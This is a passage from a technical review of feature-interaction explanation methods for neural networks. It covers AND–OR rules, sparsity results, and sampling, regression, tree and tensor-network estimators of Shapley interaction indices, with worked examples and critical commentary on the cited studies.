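| **Total strength, ignoring signs** | **11** | **21** | **9** | **9** |

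Every column reproduces all eight of the model's scores. In the second mix, for example, "bad" alone triggers only "not OR bad", which gives −3. "Not bad" triggers three rules, which give 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

### Choosing a split

To mix the two kinds of rule, Chen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on interactions shared between networks, split each masked output into an AND part and an OR part:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) - \gamma_T$$

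There is one adjustable number γ for each coalition. The dividend formula applied to the first part gives the AND rules, and the mirrored formula applied to the second gives the OR rules. An optimiser then looks for the values of γ that make the total strength as small as possible:

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|$$

Like the Lasso step in LIME, this pushes the strengths of many rules to zero. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) fit the strengths directly. They allow the output predicted by the rules for each masked input to differ from the network's output by up to 2% of the average change in output from hiding every feature.

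For "was not bad", the smallest possible total is 9. Both mixes in the table reach it, and so does any weighted average of the two. The first mix has a negative rule for "bad" alone and none for "not" alone, while the second has a positive rule for "not" alone and none for "bad" alone. The model's outputs give no reason to prefer either mix.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a real network. They extracted rules twice from the same BERT sentiment model for the same sentence, changing only the starting values of γ. Only 21% of the 100 strongest rules matched. They attribute this to separate local minima, but the total strength is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. If both searches converged fully, they must have found different sets of rules with the same total strength, as in the three-word phrase.

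They address this by fitting the rules for several networks at once. For each group of features, most of the penalty falls on the strongest effect among the networks, so once one network has a rule, the others can have it with little added penalty. This made the rules of different networks overlap more, including those of two image classifiers with different designs. But the fitting method itself favors overlap, so the increase is weak evidence that the networks work in the same way.

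### Universal matching

Dividends alone reproduce every masked output. The group's *universal matching* theorem extends this to AND and OR rules together, however the outputs are divided between them. It holds for any network, including an untrained one, and even for a table of random numbers. There are almost twice as many adjustable rules as outputs to match, so a perfect match is no evidence about how a network works.

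Some early tests have this weakness. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) used only AND rules and compared them with other explanations by their average squared error on masked inputs. For a network that detects commercials in television news, the error was about 10⁻¹¹ with the full set of dividends and 130.8 with Shapley values. The full set of dividends matches the network's output on every masked input by definition, so the first figure is only rounding error.

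Two tests also checked whether the strongest rules were the right ones. On formulas such as *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ + *x*₄*x*₆, the dividends identified every term, which again follows from how dividends are defined. A better test used networks trained to imitate known AND–OR functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the overlap between the extracted and true rules was 0.97 and 0.98 for two network designs, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index.

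Most dividends were close to zero, which was the finding that mattered for later work. Between 10 and 100 AND rules were enough to approximate the output of most of the text, image and tabular models in the study.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to explain why so few rules are enough. They measure each output relative to *v*(∅) and write ū(*m*) for the average over all masks that keep *m* features. They assume three conditions:

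1. **No very high-order interactions.** Every dividend above some order *M* is zero. This holds if all derivatives of the output above order *M* are zero.
2. **More confidence when less is hidden.** The average ū(*m*) does not fall as *m* grows.
3. **No sharp loss of confidence under masking.** For any smaller number of kept features *m*′, the average satisfies ū(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)ᵖ ū(*m*), where *p* is a positive constant. With *p* = 1.5, hiding half the features leaves at least 35% of the average score.

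The argument first limits the total of all dividends of each order, *A(k)*. These totals determine the averages:

$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A(k)$$

If the averages rise steadily and not too sharply, the totals cannot be very large. They grow roughly like *n* raised to an exponent slightly different from *p*, while the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

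A small total could still hide many strong dividends that cancel out. The last step therefore uses the ratio η, which is the size of an order's total divided by the sum of its dividends' absolute values. It is 1 if all the dividends have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. The absolute values add up to |*A(k)*|/η, so the number of dividends at or above a threshold τ is at most

$$\frac{|A(k)|}{\tau\, \eta}$$

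The theorem is therefore useful only if cancellation is limited, which amounts to a fourth condition.

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on 1,000 sentences from the SQuAD collection, with ten words per sentence as features. They counted a dividend if it was larger than 5% of the strongest one. The bounds in the last row are averages over sentences:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
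| Sentences that meet condition 2 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Dividends counted in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Dividends counted in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

All of these numbers are well below the 1,024 possible dividends. The sentences that failed the second condition had more nonzero dividends than the others, as the theory suggests, but still not many. "Was not bad" also fails the second condition, because its average score goes from 0 to −1.33, −0.67 and 3 as more words appear, but only four of its dividends are nonzero. So the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary.

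The first condition had little effect in this test because the researchers set *M* to 9, which excluded only the interaction of all ten words. The measured values of *p*, about 0.9 to 1.5, also come from inputs with ten features. If the count grew with the square of *n*, a 300-word text could have tens of thousands of interactions, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still too many for anyone to read.

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which dividends are not sparse, including random noise in the outputs and an exclusive or (XOR) of many inputs, where changing any one input changes the answer. They say tasks like XOR are not typical of classification, but a language model doing a long calculation may be closer to XOR, since one wrong digit can change the result.

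Zhang, Ren and Lou replaced the earlier conditions with two: average output must still rise as more features appear, and the gain from adding a feature must change only slightly from one addition to the next. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 sequences of averages that met both conditions and calculated the smallest total rule strength that could fit each sequence. Dividing this total by η and the permitted error gives the upper bound on the number of rules.

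Cancellation weakens this bound as well. The average η was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. If the output for the complete input is 1 and the permitted error is 0.02, the rules must add up to at least 0.98, so the bound for a typical language model is at least 0.98/(0.376 × 0.02), or about 130. A bound of 130 is a real restriction when there are about 2,000 possible rules, but it still allows a long list.

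### Measuring sparsity in current networks

Zhang and colleagues then counted rules in three kinds of network:

- **Images**: VGG-16 and three ResNet classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten regions as features.
- **Text**: language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 series on 100 sentences, with ten words or phrases as features.
- **Three-dimensional shapes**: PointNet on 100 motorbikes, with nine parts as features.

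The average number of rules above the 2% threshold ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not change much with model size. Using only the 100 strongest rules and a constant gave an average faithfulness (R²) of 0.997.

This sparsity is the strongest evidence for the programme, because universal matching does not guarantee it. With ten features, 100 rules closely fit 1,024 outputs, which would not be possible if the outputs were random numbers. But sparsity alone doesn't show that a network reasons with logical patterns, because a model that simply added up evidence from ten words would need only ten rules. Applying the same fit to an untrained network of the same design would help show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

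Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same rules recur in different inputs. They took 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, divided each face into nine parts, and collected the rules that occurred most often in a ResNet-50 classifier. The 100 most common rules covered 83.0% of the strong rules in an average photograph, compared with 68.7% for the motorbikes.

These figures are less surprising if most strong rules involve only one or two parts. Nine parts form 9 single features and 36 pairs, which give at most 90 rules with separate AND and OR versions, so a list of 100 could include them all. A stricter test would compare the coverage for each order with the coverage expected by chance.

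### How interactions change during training

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, followed the rules through training in image, text and point-cloud networks. They counted interactions above 3% of the average change in output from hiding everything, and found two phases:

1. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions. Early training removes most of the medium-order and high-order ones and strengthens those of low order.
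2. Later, the network learns interactions of higher and higher order. This phase begins at about the time when the gap between training and test error starts to grow, the usual sign of overfitting.

Random noise would produce the same starting pattern, so erratic outputs are enough to explain the medium-order interactions in an untrained network. Ten features can form 10 groups of one, 210 groups of six and one group of ten, and the noise in a dividend grows by a factor of √2 with each order. The number of groups multiplied by the noise in each is therefore largest at order six.

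Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a regression in which noise gradually fades. Because noise is stronger in high-order rules, the best fit suppresses them at first and includes them as the noise falls. The mathematics is sound under these assumptions, and the predicted distributions closely match the measured ones. But the researchers took the prediction's target rules from the finished network and chose the noise level at each stage to give the best match. The result shows that one noise parameter can describe the path of training, which is weaker than predicting it in advance.

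Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) refined the link to overfitting in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. They argue that interactions that carry over to new data become steadily rarer as the order rises, while those that don't are concentrated at medium orders. In their experiments with image and text networks, the interactions that appeared during overfitting were also concentrated at medium orders.

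A test in the 2026 paper by Zhang, Ren and Lou supports the general trend. They trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of the same image collection and checked which interactions in the first network also appeared in the second. More than 70% of the first-order interaction strength carried over, but only about 33% of the sixth-order strength did.

### Agreement between language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared rules between pairs of open language models. The researchers used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, with ten meaningful words from each prompt as features, so each prompt took 1,024 runs per model. Within a pair, the rules for both models had to explain the same next token, which both models ranked highly. The researchers counted a rule as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

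For each prompt, the models shared only 2 to 22 rules, while 58 to 78 rules were not shared. The shared rules were stronger on average and involved fewer words. To measure similarity, Lou and colleagues added up the effects of each kind and calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non-shared}}|}$$

The value was 61–77% for pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and lower for older ones, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that better models are converging on common patterns.

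The measure makes agreement look larger than it is, because positive and negative effects cancel before the division. Suppose the shared rules add up to 2, and the other rules contribute +5 and −4. Then κ is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, even though the absolute effects of the other rules add up to 9. Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling rules as noise. They may be right, but then most of the rules their method extracts would be noise.

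Some of the models are also related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, one of the advanced models, is based on a LLaMA model. Two extractions from one BERT model could differ greatly, so a second extraction from each model would make the study easier to interpret. Without one, a rule that two models don't share could reflect either a real difference between them or a different choice between equally good splits.

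### Small changes to a prompt

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, used the rules to measure how language models react to unimportant changes, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, with five versions of the formatting around each question. The features were words in the question and the options. They counted only rules with more than about 10% of the strongest rule's strength.

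The measure divides the size of the change in each rule's strength by the average of its absolute strengths before and after. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign reverses. The average across rules ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lower figure would require every rule to shrink to 22% of its former strength, if all rules shrank equally.

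When the answer changed, about half of the strong rules reversed sign and only 2.7–6.8% stayed similar. Most rules were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that checking only the answers misses instability inside the model.

The rules may instead be an unstable description of a fairly stable model. The researchers extracted AND and OR rules separately for each version of the prompt, and small changes in the outputs could favour a different split between the two types. The scores do contain some information about the model, because models with less stable rules also gave less consistent answers. But the method finds large changes in most rules even when the answer is unchanged, so its repeatability needs to be checked.

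The comparisons between models are more convincing, since an unstable method would affect both models. Sensitivity was lower with instruction fine-tuning, larger size, a dense design instead of one that activates different subnetworks for different inputs, and worked examples in the prompt. In each case, the improvement was mainly in low-order rules. The ranking of models also barely changed when the threshold varied between 0.05 and 0.20.

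### Fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing language model on examples of the desired answers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked why it sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotional comments, legal questions and general instructions, and tracked which rules disappeared, survived or emerged.

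Most of the rules that disappeared involved many words, had effects that largely cancelled out, and did not occur in a second language model. The rules that survived were simpler and usually favoured the correct answer. The others disappeared very early, for example within the first 1,000 training steps. After that, the models mostly learned new rules that resembled the ones they had lost, while the gap between training and test error grew.

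Zhang and colleagues suggest using the rules to decide when to stop training. An ordinary test on held-out examples already gives a warning of overfitting, and it takes one model run per example, while finding the rules takes about a thousand. The rules would be useful in practice only if they gave the warning earlier or showed which behaviour is getting worse.

### Objections and replies

In their papers, Ren, Zhang and colleagues respond to a wider criticism of explanations fitted after training. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that such explanations can do harm in high-stakes decisions when they are inaccurate, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who called relying on them in medicine a false hope. The group also accepts that a surrogate can match a network's outputs without working the same way.

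They reply that AND–OR rules have four properties that earlier explanations lacked. The rules match every masked output, few of them are strong, the same ones recur in different inputs, and a given rule tends to favour the same class wherever it occurs. The first property is automatic. The other three are findings about networks, and they make the rules a useful summary of a network's behaviour. But these findings don't show that the network computes its answer by applying those rules, since different sets of rules can match the same outputs.

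Zhang, Ren and Lou now state the claim more cautiously in their discussion. They write that AND–OR rules are not the only possible representation, and that their method projects whatever patterns a network has onto these rules. On that view, the phrase "not AND bad" describes how the output changes when words are hidden, without specifying what happens inside the network.

A second difficulty is the choice of features. Most of the experiments use about ten, because an exact calculation for n features takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. In the ImageNet tests, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and masked only the ten with the highest activation, leaving the other 15 visible. In the text tests, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. The rules therefore describe the selected features against a fixed background, and a different selection could give different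 rules.

The definition of a strong rule also varies, which makes counts hard to compare:

| Subject of the study | Features | Smallest effect counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity theorem, language models | 10 words | 5% of the strongest effect |
| Changes during training | 10 patches for images | 3% of the average change from hiding everything |
| Sparsity in current networks | 9 or 10 | 2% of the average change from hiding everything |
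| Prompt sensitivity | words in questions and options | about 10% of the strongest effect |

When the threshold for a strong rule depends on the strongest effect, one very strong rule can raise the threshold above many others. The number of strong rules then falls even though the weaker ones have not changed. Faithfulness with a fixed number of rules is a better measure because it includes the errors from everything left out.

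The baseline also affects sparsity. The 2021 study adjusted its baseline values within a narrow range to make the rules sparser. Later studies replace a word with a mask token or a special vector, and an image patch with the average colour. For a motorbike part made of points, they replace the points with copies at the centre of the object.

Independent tests would also help. Nearly all of these results come from Zhang's group. Qin and colleagues work at Tongji University, but their senior author, Wen Shen, was also an author of the 2023 sparsity theorem. In the group's own early experiments, two five-layer networks that differed only in their starting weights had an interaction similarity of 0.25 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means identical. Training the networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes in the input raised the similarity to between 0.47 and 0.63.

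## Estimating interactions by sampling and regression

Computing time limits the studies of AND–OR rules to about ten features. Computing exact dividends for 20 features takes 1,048,576 model runs, or about 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. Thirty features would take more than three years.

Even if running the model took no compute, the number of scores would still be a problem. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four, and someone has to calculate, store and read a score for each.

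The number of scores and the number of model runs don't always rise together. The dividend of one pair takes only four runs, and different pairs share most of them, so 5,051 runs are enough for every single-feature and pair dividend of 100 features. But each of those runs hides at least 98 features. The Shapley interaction index averages over all contexts, so an exact score for even one pair depends on all 2ⁿ outputs. Computing this index only for pairs therefore gives fewer scores but saves no runs, unless the investigator also samples the coalitions or knows something about the model's structure.

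### Larger units and lower orders

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to use larger features. If an investigator divides a 100-word text into ten phrases, 1,024 runs cover every coalition. However, this hides interactions within a phrase. In "was not bad", treating "not bad" as one unit gives it a dividend of 2, the sum of −1, −3 and 6. That total is correct, but a reader can't tell from it that one word reverses the other.

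Stopping at a low order loses the larger interactions or spreads them over smaller groups of features. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues measured this loss on artificial functions with a single interaction, using an R² that weights coalitions by the Shapley kernel. Shapley values had an R² of 0.11 when the interaction involved four features and −0.57 when it involved eight. On real models, adding pairwise interactions usually improved the fit greatly.

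### SHAP-IQ: using each run for every group

The older way to estimate the Shapley interaction index uses random orders of the features, as for Shapley values. Each order provides information only about groups of features that are adjacent in it. With 20 features, one order covers 19 of the 190 pairs, which take about 40 model runs to measure, and 18 of the 1,140 triples.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, in *SHAP-IQ*, avoided this waste by rewriting the index as a weighted sum over all coalitions:

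$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S|-|S \cap T|}\; p\big(|T \setminus S|\big)\,\big[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\big]$$

Here *p* is the weight that the index gives to a context with that many other features. The outputs in the sum are the same for every group *S*, and only the weights differ. One run can therefore update all the scores. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes, as long as random sampling would be expected to draw that many anyway.
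2. Draw other coalitions at random and run the model on each.
3. For each group, multiply the output (minus *v*(∅)) by the group's weight, divide by the probability of drawing that coalition, and average the results. Add the exact contribution from step 1.

For "not, bad" in the three-word phrase, the weight is +1/2 if the coalition contains both words or neither, and −1/2 if it contains only one. Suppose we skip step 1 and draw all eight coalitions with equal probability. Each draw gives an estimate of plus or minus four times the output. For example, the estimate is 12 from "bad", 8 from "not bad" and 0 from "was". The eight possible estimates average 6.5, the exact score. The run on "not bad" also gives an estimate of −8 for the pair "was, not", whose exact score is 0.5.

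SHAP-IQ is unbiased, and its estimates converge to the exact scores as the sample grows. If σ² is the variance of a single draw, the probability of an error larger than ε after *K* draws is at most σ²/(*K*ε²). In the example, σ² is 23.75, so after 100 draws the probability of an error larger than 1 is at most 24%. An investigator can also estimate σ² from the sample and update the estimates for selected groups only. The method works for any index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, but for Faith-Shap it covers only groups of the maximum order, because no explicit formula of this kind was known for smaller groups.

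The estimates are noisy because each draw is proportional to the model's output, which is much larger than the interaction being estimated. In one comparison, on a sentence from a film review, Fumagalli and colleagues got more accurate scores up to order four by stopping after step 1 and leaving out the random draws.

### SVARM-IQ: sampling in strata

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduce the noise by sorting coalitions into *strata*, groups in which the outputs are likely to be similar. For a feature group *S* of size *k*, a stratum contains all coalitions that keep the same members *W* of the group and the same number ℓ of other features. If $\bar v_{W,\ell}$ is the average output in a stratum, the Shapley interaction index is

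$$I(S) = \frac{1}{n-k+1} \sum_{\ell=0}^{n-k} \sum_{W \subseteq S} (-1)^{k-|W|}\, \bar v_{W,\ell}$$

The algorithm draws a coalition size at random, then a coalition of that size. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum for each group, so a single run of the model still updates every score. For the pair "not, bad", the coalition "was, bad" belongs to the stratum where only *bad* is kept from the pair and one other word is present. Like SHAP-IQ, the method runs the model on all of the smallest and largest coalitions.

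Strata help most when the output depends on how many features are present. If a model's output rises with the length of the text, the strata averages account for that rise, but in SHAP-IQ it adds noise to every draw. Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that the stratified method is unbiased under mild assumptions and gave bounds on its error.

Stratified sampling breaks down when there are too few runs for the number of strata. With 20 features, the pairs have 14,440 strata in total and the triples have 164,160. In 1,000 runs, the coalition that keeps only a particular pair has about a one-in-four chance of being drawn. It is the only coalition in its stratum, so if it isn't drawn, the published algorithm leaves that stratum's average at its starting value of zero.

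### KernelSHAP-IQ: regression one order at a time

KernelSHAP and Faith-Shap both get their scores from a regression. For a long time, nobody knew whether a regression could also produce the Shapley interaction index, but *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can for pairs of features.

Their method first fits the Shapley values, as KernelSHAP does. It then fits the pair scores to whatever the Shapley values failed to predict, using this formula:

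$$\hat v_2(T) = \sum_{i \in T} \phi_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\substack{\{i,j\} \subseteq N \\ |\{i,j\} \cap T| = 1}} I(ij)$$

The second sum covers the pairs that the mask splits, keeping one member and hiding the other. For the coalition "bad", the Shapley value alone predicts 1/3. The mask splits "not, bad" (6.5) and "was, bad" (0.5), so the prediction falls by half their sum, 3.5, to −3.17, close to the model's −3. Each higher order is fitted to the remaining error in the same way. For triples and above, Fumagalli and colleagues have only a conjecture supported by numerical checks.

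They also offer an inconsistent variant, which may not reach the exact scores even after evaluating every coalition. It is still among the better performers in benchmarks.

Regression usually needs fewer runs than SHAP-IQ for the same accuracy. But like PolySHAP, it needs more runs than it has coefficients, so scoring all pairs of 100 features takes more than 5,000 runs. Solving the equations also becomes computationally demanding, since those for the 161,700 triples of 100 features form a matrix with 26 billion entries. Regression also lacks a general error bound like SHAP-IQ's, because KernelSHAP-style estimators are difficult to analyze theoretically.

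### How the noise grows with the order

Thies and colleagues proved in 2026 how quickly sampling noise grows when every run serves every group, as in SHAP-IQ. They assume that the sampler draws each coalition size with equal probability. For the Shapley interaction index of a group of *k* ≥ 2 features, estimated from *m* masks, the variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat I(S)\big] \;\le\; C_k\, \frac{v_{\max}^2\; n^{k-1}}{m}$$

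where $v_{\max}$ is the largest absolute output and $C_k$ depends only on the order. For single features, log *n* takes the place of $n^{k-1}$.

Their proof also contains an exact expression for the factor that multiplies $v_{\max}^2/m$, so we can put in numbers. For a pair among 20 features the factor is 57.7. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the sample has 10,000 masks, the standard deviation is at most √(57.7/10,000), or 0.076. The same calculation gives these limits for other cases:

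| Order | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

An error of 0.76 would obscure almost any triple interaction in a model whose outputs never exceed 1. Even for pairwise interactions among 20 features, guaranteeing a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 577,000 masks, more than half of all possible coalitions.

Much of the noise comes from a few rare masks. With 20 features, the sampler draws the mask that keeps only a particular pair about once in 3,990 runs, but it has a weight of 1/19 in the pair's score. To compensate, the estimator multiplies the model's output for that mask by 210 when it is drawn. The mask that hides only that pair has the same problem, and the two masks account for 38% of the factor of 57.7. Running every one of the smallest and largest coalitions removes these jumps, but with many features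 the budget covers only the very smallest and largest sizes.

A model that always outputs 1 reaches this worst-case bound, even though it has no interactions. SHAP-IQ estimates that model's scores without error because it subtracts *v*(∅). But a model that outputs 0 when everything is hidden and 1 otherwise has almost the same variance under purely random sampling, and its true pair scores are only about −0.05.

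The growth with *n* comes from sharing one sample among all groups. If the sampler instead matched one group's weights, the variance would be at most $4^k v_{\max}^2/m$ for any number of features. But each group would then need its own sample, so 4,950 pairs would need 4,950 samples. With the Banzhaf interaction index, one sample is enough. The index weights all contexts equally, so drawing every coalition with equal probability matches the weights of every group, and the smaller bound holds for each of them.

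### Exact scores for trees

This sampling is unnecessary for decision trees. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP-IQ in *Beyond TreeSHAP*. The method calculates exact interactions of any order for models such as random forests and XGBoost.

When a tree tests a hidden feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. Suppose one leaf predicts 8, all other leaves predict 0, and an applicant reaches that leaf by passing a test on income and another on age. Half of the training data passes each test. With both features hidden, the leaf contributes 8 × ½ × ½ = 2. Revealing either feature alone gives 4, and revealing both gives 8, so the interaction is 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 2.

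In general, revealing feature *j* multiplies a leaf's contribution by some factor $q_j$, which is zero if the input fails the test. The interaction of a group *S* at that leaf, with the features in *T* already present, is therefore a simple product:

$$\Delta_S(T) = R_T \prod_{j \in S} (q_j - 1)$$

Here $R_T$ is the leaf's contribution when the model is given only *T*. In the example, the product is 2 × (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2. A feature that the path never tests has a factor of 1, which makes the product zero because 1 − 1 = 0. A group of features can interact only if they all appear on the path to the same leaf, so trees six levels deep have no interactions above order six.

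TreeSHAP-IQ adds up these products over all contexts in a single pass through the tree, using polynomials to keep track of contexts of different sizes. The time for order *k* grows with the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and the number of groups of size *k* that contain a given feature. With 20 features, each feature belongs to 19 pairs and 171 triples. The method was about 10,000 times faster than a naive calculation on a credit dataset with 20 features and about 100 times faster on one with 11, but no faster on a dataset of California house prices with 8. For one credit applicant, Muschalik and colleagues calculated every order up to seven and found that orders six and seven had almost no effect.

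"Exact" here means exact for this way of hiding features, which is close to conditional replacement. Marginal replacement multiplies the computation by the number of background rows, and the paper recommends other algorithms for it.

### Tensor networks

The 2ⁿ outputs of a model can be arranged in a table with *n* dimensions, each with two positions, "kept" and "hidden". A *tensor network* stores such a table as many small, linked tables. If the outputs have a simple enough structure, the small tables take up little space and still reproduce the large one.

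*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the fact that a network like this is also a formula, so it accepts values between "kept" and "hidden". In the formula for the three-word phrase, $v = -n - 3b + 6nb + wnb$, switching "bad" from hidden to kept changes the output by −3 + 6*n* + *wn*. If we set the other words to the same value *t*, the change is −3 + 6*t* + *t*², and its average for *t* between 0 and 1 is −3 + 3 + 1/3 = 1/3, the Shapley value of "bad". For the pair "not, bad", the same procedure gives 6 + *t*, whose average is 6.5, the Shapley interaction score. A polynomial like this is fully determined by at most as many points as there are features. Scoring a pair among 20 features takes 76 evaluations of the network, compared with a million runs of the model.

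The method applies directly to a model that has this form. Any other model needs a fitted surrogate, and the scores are then exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's error is at most ε on every coalition, the error in an interaction of order *k* is at most 2ᵏε. This bound is hard to use because finding the largest error would require running the model on every coalition.

The researchers tested fitted surrogates on a neural network trained on a small diabetes dataset. Each surrogate used about 250 model runs and served 100 similar cases. The table shows the cosine similarity to the exact scores, where 1 is perfect:

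| Order | Tensor network | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 runs | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

Single-feature scores were excellent, pair scores were mediocre and triple scores were close to useless for both methods. The KernelSHAP-IQ figures look odd. These datasets have at most about 1,024 coalitions, so 1,000 runs should come close to the exact answer, and ten times as many runs should not make single-feature scores worse. The baseline may have been set up to explain a slightly different value function.

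Heidari and colleagues report speed-ups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ, excluding the time to fit the surrogate. For pairs, the tensor network took 3.9 milliseconds per case without fitting and 69.3 with it, while KernelSHAP-IQ took 87.5 milliseconds with 100 runs and 633 with 1,000. With fitting included, the speed-up on this dataset is therefore about 1.3 to 9 times, and depends on having many similar cases to explain.

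Estimating higher-order interactions also requires a larger network. On an artificial function with known interactions, a network with links of size 3 reached an R² of 0.96 for single features but only 0.74 for triples. With links of size 5, both values were at least 0.99.

TN-SHAP-G, the surrogate for molecules and other graphs, is also a tensor network. Heidari and Rabusseau report a cosine similarity above 0.99 for its Shapley values with as few as 50 model runs. Its links follow the molecule's bonds, so the design assumes that atoms affect one another mainly through their neighbours. If distant atoms interact strongly, information about the interaction has to pass through every link between them, so the network needs much larger links or a different layout.

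### Which estimator works best

Researchers usually test these methods with shapiq, an open-source Python package. It includes seven algorithms for estimating interactions and another seven for Shapley values, along with 100 benchmark problems in 2,042 precomputed configurations. Some of the problems concern something other than the features of one prediction. In data valuation, for example, the "features" are training examples, and the score is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples left after others are removed.

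Muschalik and colleagues compared the estimators by their squared error and by how many of the five strongest scores they identified. Regression methods, including both versions of KernelSHAP-IQ, were best for explaining single predictions, while stratified methods were best for data valuation and for choosing members of an ensemble. SHAP-IQ and random orders ranked in the middle.

This pattern fits how the methods work. A model trained on more data is usually more accurate, so coalition size predicts much of the score and stratifying by size helps. It helps less with a classifier, whose output can jump when one word appears, however many other words are present. The dividends were also mostly of low order for single predictions, which suits a regression with few terms, and of higher order in data valuation.

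The earlier SHAP-IQ experiments also had mixed results. On 50 film reviews of 14 words each, SHAP-IQ clearly beat random orders for the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices, but regression beat SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap. On artificial functions with 30 features and 50 interactions of all sizes, SHAP-IQ beat regression as well. Regression on pairs is the sensible default for explaining a single prediction with a few dozen features at most. Checking the result with a second estimator takes little extra computation because it can often reuse the same runs.

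These benchmarks cover mostly small problems. The largest budget in the SHAP-IQ experiments was 16,384 runs, enough to test every coalition of words in a 14-word review, and shapiq stores complete outputs only for problems with up to 16 features. Above that size, its exact scores come from decision trees or artificial functions with known interactions, so it provides little evidence about neural networks with long inputs. One small group of researchers wrote SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, TreeSHAP-IQ and the package that compares them.

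## Estimating interactions among hundreds of features

For an input with 100 features, a regression on every group of up to five features would need more than 79 million coefficients. Newer methods assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those directly, without listing the groups.

Robert Dorfman noted that pooling blood samples from many soldiers reduces the number of syphilis tests, because one negative result clears everyone in the pool. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) applied this *group testing* to dividends. Suppose we run the model on only the four coalitions of "was not bad" that keep "was", and calculate dividends for the other two words. The result for "not, bad" is 7, which is the pair's dividend of 6 plus the dividend of 1 for all three words. Such a sum is called a *bin*. If a bin contains only one nonzero dividend, their algorithm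 can identify that dividend and subtract it from the bins of other sets of masks, which may leave another bin with only one nonzero dividend.

This *sparse Möbius transform* needs a number of runs proportional to *Kn* when *K* dividends are nonzero, or to *Kt* log *n* when none involves more than *t* features. These results assume that the nonzero dividends are scattered at random. On three real models with about 20 features each, a few thousand of the million possible dividends gave an R² close to 1. But Kang and colleagues reported a year later that the algorithm fails in practice because dividends amplify noise.

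### Fourier coefficients

Their solution was to search for a different set of numbers. The *Fourier coefficient* of a group *T* is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

An output gets a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For "not, bad", the coalitions with both words or neither have outputs of 0, 0, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Those with exactly one of the words have outputs of −1, −3, −1 and −3, which add up to −8, so the coefficient is (5 + 8)/8 = 13/8.

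Like dividends, the coefficients reproduce every masked output:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

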